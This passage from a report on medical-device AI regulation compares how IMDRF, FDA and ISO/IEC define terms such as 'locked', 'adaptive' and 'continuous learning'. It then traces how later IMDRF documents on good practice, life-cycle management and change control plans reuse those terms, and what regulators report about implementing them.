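The summariser might also save notes about earlier patients and read them before it writes about the next one. Its behaviour would then change with each exposure to data, on an ongoing basis, during operation. It would meet every condition for continuous learning except training, but a regulator would have much the same worries about it. In its 2026 draft on the AI life cycle, IMDRF says that devices with generative or adaptive models may need additional considerations.

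### The American terms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already defined "locked" in an April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The paper was among the group's starting materials, and the draft's sentence about the benefit of learning from real-world use follows it almost word for word. The paper defines a locked algorithm as one that "provides the same result each time the same input is applied" and does not change with use. It defines an adaptive algorithm as one that changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input can give a different output before and after an update. The group adopted neither definition, and its document has no entry for "adaptive".

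An advantage of FDA's definition of "locked" is that an engineer can partly test it by running the same scan through the software twice. The group's definition depends on what changes someone has permitted. The two definitions can conflict for a generative model that chooses its words partly at random. Such a model may write two different summaries of the same record even when nobody is allowed to change it, so it is locked under the group's definition but not under FDA's.

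The American terms "locked" and "adaptive" also overlap. According to the paper, makers may update locked algorithms manually, so the ward program with quarterly retraining can count as locked. But the retraining is also a defined learning process that can change the output for the same patient, so the program fits the description of an adaptive algorithm as well. The FDA described the two as ends of a spectrum, which makes the overlap less of a contradiction but also means the labels alone cannot determine which rules should apply.

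The paper was for discussion only and set no policy. FDA's current advice is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a manufacturer describes future changes to a device, and FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each. FDA issued one version of this guidance on 4 December 2024 and the current one on 18 August 2025, according to Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

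Some of the vocabulary in the 2024 version, FDA (2024), is very close to the group's. A plan should state whether changes will be uniform across all devices ("homogenous or global") or differ between sites or patients ("heterogenous or local"). It should also give the expected frequency of updates, which is roughly what the group's abandoned "timing" might have covered. FDA still uses "locked", but as a matter of degree, describing a device that its maker updates once a year or less as "primarily 'locked'".

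"Continuous learning", however, has a different meaning. FDA uses it for changes that software implements automatically, as opposed to manual changes, which involve some human input, review or decision. How often the device changes is a separate question. Jha, in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, a summary of the August 2025 version by a regulatory specialist at an engineering firm, reports the same use of the term. The three sets of definitions therefore sort the ward program differently, assuming that no person reviews the updates it makes to itself:

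| Change to the ward program | IMDRF | ISO/IEC | FDA guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quarterly retraining by the maker | Batch | Probably not continuous | Manual |
| Automatic recalibration at one site | Batch | Unclear | Continuous |
| Automatic nightly update | Probably batch | Continuous | Continuous |
| Automatic update after every outcome | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous |

FDA also gives more weight to the effect of a change than to its cause. Jha describes an example from the guidance that resembles the ward program. The maker of a patient monitor has a plan that allows retraining to reduce false alarms. The retrained model also predicts instability earlier, and the maker would like to advertise this. The plan allowed the retraining, but it does not cover the new claim, which needs a new application. The group's list of effects includes an amended intended use, whereas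 FDA's 2024 text requires changes under a plan to stay within the existing intended use.

The conflict over "continuous learning" could cause trouble for a company that sells in several countries. If the ward program recalibrates itself automatically, the statement "this device does not use continuous learning" is true in IMDRF's terms but false in FDA's. FDA considers automatic changes more complex to review, suggests makers set clear limits on them, and recommends discussing them with the agency before applying. The company would do better to leave the term out and write that the software refits its risk scores at a single hospital, without human review, whenever sensitivity there falls below 0.80.

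## How regulators and later IMDRF documents have used the terms

The AIMD group had expected to build on its own vocabulary, but the Management Committee gave the work to a different group. The AIMD group's schedule from September 2022, in IMDRF's slides, had even included a discussion of how to nominate the next chair.

### The successor group

IMDRF established the Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled Working Group (the AI/ML group) in summer 2023, and the group began meeting monthly on 13 September. Its chairs were Matthew Diamond of the FDA and Russell Pearson of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator. By early 2026 Gabriela Commatteo, also of the MHRA, had replaced Pearson, according to IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Working Group Update* (2026).

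Little is known about the handover. In their 2023 slide presentation, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Enabled (AI/ML) Working Group*, Diamond and Pearson called the group new and noted that it had no publications yet. They used "MLMD" but mentioned neither the AIMD group nor its document. They started from ten principles of good machine learning practice that the American, Canadian and British regulators had already published. The new group's agenda therefore seems to have come from those three regulators rather than from the Korean-led group's plans.

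Some people were involved in both groups. IMDRF's page for the later group, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled*, lists 46 participants besides the chairs, about as many as the AIMD group had. They include Kuniki Imagawa, the Japanese official who had given talks on the AIMD group's work, and three officials from the South Korean ministry. The list includes no one from China, which had one of the larger delegations in the AIMD group.

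### The good practice principles

The AI/ML group's first document was *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (IMDRF N88, 2025). Its ten principles include keeping training data independent of test data and monitoring devices after release. Its footnotes cite the 2022 vocabulary for four technical terms: AI-enabled medical devices, bias, training and test datasets, and reference standards. The document defines no technical terms itself.

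The citations for datasets and reference standards lead to matching entries in the 2022 document, but it has no entry for "AI-enabled medical devices". It defines machine learning-enabled devices, a narrower category. The footnote next to the "AI-enabled medical devices" citation points to the 2013 document on software, which covers a different subject. The maker of a sepsis alarm built on doctors' rules could not tell from either document whether its product is "AI-enabled".

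The documents also differ slightly in their wording on bias. The 2022 document defines bias as any systematic difference in treatment, some of which is wanted. The principles call for managing "unintended bias", but bias can be intended and still unwanted. For example, a company might knowingly train a leukaemia detector only on adults because children's samples are hard to get. The resulting bias is arguably intended, but doctors who treat children would not want it.

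### What the life cycle draft took over

The group's second document, a 2026 draft on managing AI over a device's life cycle, from planning to withdrawal (N93), takes much more from the 2022 document. It repeats the definitions of MLMD, model and validation, and cites the source each time.

The draft treats the term "validation" most carefully. It quotes the definition from device regulation and, in a footnote, the AIMD group's full warning about the word. It mostly follows the group's advice, using "tuning" for the step that engineers often call validation. But it has a section on "external validation of the model", meaning tests on separate data, and includes "data validation" in a list of security measures. The qualifiers in both phrases let a reader distinguish them from validation of the device.

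The draft misuses one technical term when it describes training as adjusting the model's parameters, "such as weights and hyperparameters". The 2022 document treats hyperparameters as part of tuning, and a training algorithm does not learn them. A company that followed the draft's wording might report a change to the number of layers in its network as routine retraining.

The draft also adopts the 2022 concept of a heterogeneous change, one that is not the same everywhere, and distinguishes two types. In "customization", someone picks settings for a site from a range the maker has already validated. In "localization", someone retrains the model on the site's own data.

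This matters for the ward program from the previous section, which warns nurses when a patient is getting worse. If its maker has tested three alert limits and a hospital chooses the lowest, the change is customization, and the maker already has evidence on how the program performs at that limit. It is localization if the program refits its risk scores to the hospital's own patients, which produces a version nobody has tested before. The 2022 scheme would label both changes "heterogeneous" without distinguishing between them.

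### From "machine learning-enabled" to "AI-enabled"

The life cycle draft is about "AI-enabled medical devices", which IMDRF says include MLMDs. The new name should widen the scope to cover AI that doesn't learn from data, a category the AIMD group had dropped by March 2021.

On a close reading, the new definition may cover no more devices than the old one. IMDRF adapted the old wording, so that an AI-enabled device is one that uses AI or machine learning, in part or in whole, to achieve its intended medical purpose. But the definition adds that the device incorporates one or more models for that purpose, and the draft defines a model, in wording copied from the 2022 document, as the result of an ML training algorithm learning from data. Any device that meets both conditions uses machine learning for its medical purpose, so it is an MLMD. The rule-based sepsis alarm has no model in this sense,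 so the new definition excludes it. Elsewhere in the draft, IMDRF advises makers to consider whether an AI model or "a rules-based approach" suits the device better, which suggests that it treats rules as an alternative to AI.

This probably happened by accident when a definition was copied into a document with a wider title. Defining "model" more broadly, or acknowledging that the two terms cover the same products, would easily fix it.

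### "Adaptive", "adaptable" and "drift"

The life cycle draft uses neither "locked" nor the 2022 document's term "continuous learning". It calls models that continue to learn after their release "adaptive", which is closer to the language of the FDA's 2019 discussion paper.

The draft's section on informing users sorts models into those with no planned updates, those that will receive discrete updates, and "autonomously adaptable" ones that install their own. "No planned updates" is close to one of the meanings of "locked" that the AIMD group had recorded, and is much clearer. Discrete updates correspond to batch learning after sale. A model is autonomously adaptable if it updates itself, whether or not it learns from each exposure to data, so the class resembles what the FDA calls continuous learning. A ward program that retrained itself every night would clearly belong in this class, but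 its classification under the 2022 definitions was uncertain.

But IMDRF has not settled on the new words. A passage on monitoring in the draft starts with "adaptive" devices and then discusses "adaptable" ones, apparently meaning the same thing. It describes adaptable devices as those that "can have their algorithms and learning processes modified". Taken literally, that covers almost any software whose maker can send out an update. The draft defines neither word, so a company would have to work out the meaning from context, which is the problem the AIMD group was set up to solve.

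The draft also replaces the 2022 term "environmental change" with "drift", which it uses for cases in which performance falls even though the model has not changed. It attributes drift to the three causes that the AIMD group listed, which are changes in the input data, the patient population and clinical practice, and adds a slow build-up of biases in the data. Engineers already say "drift", so the new word will probably be easier for them. The old term was more neutral, since a change in a device's surroundings can also improve its performance.

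### Generative AI

Unlike the 2022 document, the life cycle draft covers generative models, and some of its advice shows where the borrowed terms no longer fit well.

Its list of risks includes a device getting worse because a third party changes a general-purpose model inside it. Suppose the ward program uses another company's language model to summarise patients' records, and that company releases a new version. The model is part of the device, so in the 2022 terms this is a change to the device. But the scheme calls a change external when the developer or user updates the device, and here neither did. The maker might not notice until the summaries began to leave things out. IMDRF advises makers to check a supplier's version history, how often the supplier updates its model and how long it has committed to supporting the model.

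Generative models can also give different outputs for the same input, which makes it harder to apply the 2022 entry on reliability ("consistent intended behavior and results"). The program could write 100 different summaries of one record and still be consistent in the way that matters to a nurse, if all 100 mention the patient's penicillin allergy. The draft suggests measures that allow for such variation and monitoring that distinguishes it from drift, but it does not revise the definition.

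Even the definition of a model fits language models slightly awkwardly, since it refers to "an inference or prediction". A language model technically meets the definition because it predicts the next word, but few doctors would call a summary of a patient's stay a prediction.

### Status of the life cycle draft

The group submitted the draft to the Management Committee on 16 January 2026. At its closed session on 12 and 13 March, the committee agreed to a 90-day public consultation, according to IMDRF's *Outcome Statement 29th Session of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum* (2026). The consultation ran from 11 April to 11 July, according to IMDRF's consultation page (2026).

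The text still appears to be a draft, so its wording could change. The 2022 vocabulary was approved almost five months after its consultation closed, and at that pace the committee would approve this document around the start of December 2026. The group also planned to propose new projects during the year, but none it has announced so far is a revision of the vocabulary.

### Change control plans

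*Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), or N90, came from a separate IMDRF group that works on software as a medical device and has Canadian and American chairs. Ten organisations and individuals submitted 143 comments on the draft in late 2025. IMDRF published the final text on 6 August 2026 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

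The AIMD group's scheme for describing changes would seem made for such plans, but the document does not cite the 2022 vocabulary. It does use some of the same words:

| Aspect of a change in the 2022 document | Nearest item in a change control plan |
| --- | --- |
| Cause | Description of the change and the reason for it |
| Effect | Expected performance, benefits and risks |
| Trigger | No direct equivalent, though a plan can give the expected frequency of updates |
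| Domain | "Homogeneous" or "heterogeneous", also called global or local |
| Effectuation | Automatic, manual or a combination |

The words for domain match most closely. They probably came from the AIMD group through the FDA, whose 2024 guidance on change plans has the same pairs of terms, the same question about frequency and the same division into automatic and manual changes. One of the group's two chairs is from the FDA. The reference list also includes a set of principles on change plans for "machine learning-enabled medical devices", so the group knew that term and chose a wider scope.

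The 2026 document applies the borrowed terms to all medical device software, whereas the AIMD group's scheme covered only changes specific to machine learning. A change to a hand-written dosing formula can therefore now be homogeneous or heterogeneous too. The 2026 document is narrower than the 2022 scheme on intended use, because it follows the FDA in limiting a plan to changes within the device's original intended use.

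IMDRF also raises the problem of how global and local changes interact, which the 2022 scheme leaves out. Suppose one hospital's copy of the ward program raises its risk scores in February because it has been missing patients. In April the maker sends every hospital a retrained model that no longer underestimates the risk. If the local correction stays in place, that hospital's scores will be too high and its nurses will get more false alarms. If the update deletes the correction, the maker has to check that the new model works there without it. Each change could be harmless alone and pass its own test. IMDRF suggests that makers assess the cumulative effect of all the changes, and warns that some jurisdictions may not allow local ones.

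### What regulators report and what they write

IMDRF asks its members and official observers each year whether they have implemented its documents. Two entries for the 2022 vocabulary changed between IMDRF's 2025 table and its table of 1 September 2026. Singapore moved from partly implemented to implemented, and Australia from not implemented to partly implemented.

| Status of the 2022 vocabulary | September 2025 | September 2026 |
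| --- | --- | --- |
| Implemented | Canada, China, EU, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Switzerland, US | The same eight and Singapore |
| Partly implemented | Japan, Singapore | Australia, Japan |
| Not implemented | Argentina, Australia, Brazil | Argentina, Brazil |
| Not applicable | UK | UK |

Nine of 14 is a respectable number for a voluntary document, but it is weak evidence that regulators use the terms. "Implemented" means that a jurisdiction follows "all relevant elements, concepts and principles" of a document, and each regulator decides for itself whether it meets that definition. The table includes no evidence for any entry. Implementation is also unusually hard to assess for a vocabulary, which contains no requirement that a regulator could write into law or fail to enforce. An official could fairly answer "implemented" if the agency's rules merely don't contradict the document.

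Some of the entries are hard to reconcile. The UK describes the vocabulary as not applicable but reports that it has implemented the good practice principles, which depend on the vocabulary for several of their terms. Its regulator also co-chairs the group that is reusing the definitions. Russia reports that it has implemented the vocabulary but not the principles. Between 2025 and 2026, the United States downgraded its entry for a 2014 document on software risk from implemented to partly implemented, although the document had not changed. American practice may have shifted, or a different official may have filled in the form.

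The term "machine learning-enabled medical device" has gained some acceptance in regulators' own documents. The American, Canadian and British regulators used it in the titles of two sets of joint principles, one on change control plans and one, from June 2024, on transparency. The British regulator uses the term in these joint publications while reporting that the 2022 IMDRF document that defines it does not apply.

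The FDA also uses different words in the title of a draft guidance, "Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions", according to comments on the draft by the National Health Council, an American association of patient organisations. That title replaces "machine learning" with "artificial intelligence" and refers to software functions instead of whole devices. The title and the FDA's different meaning of "continuous learning" suggest that a regulator can follow the vocabulary loosely and still report it as implemented. For manufacturers, the FDA's guidance is a better source than the table for what a term means in an American application.
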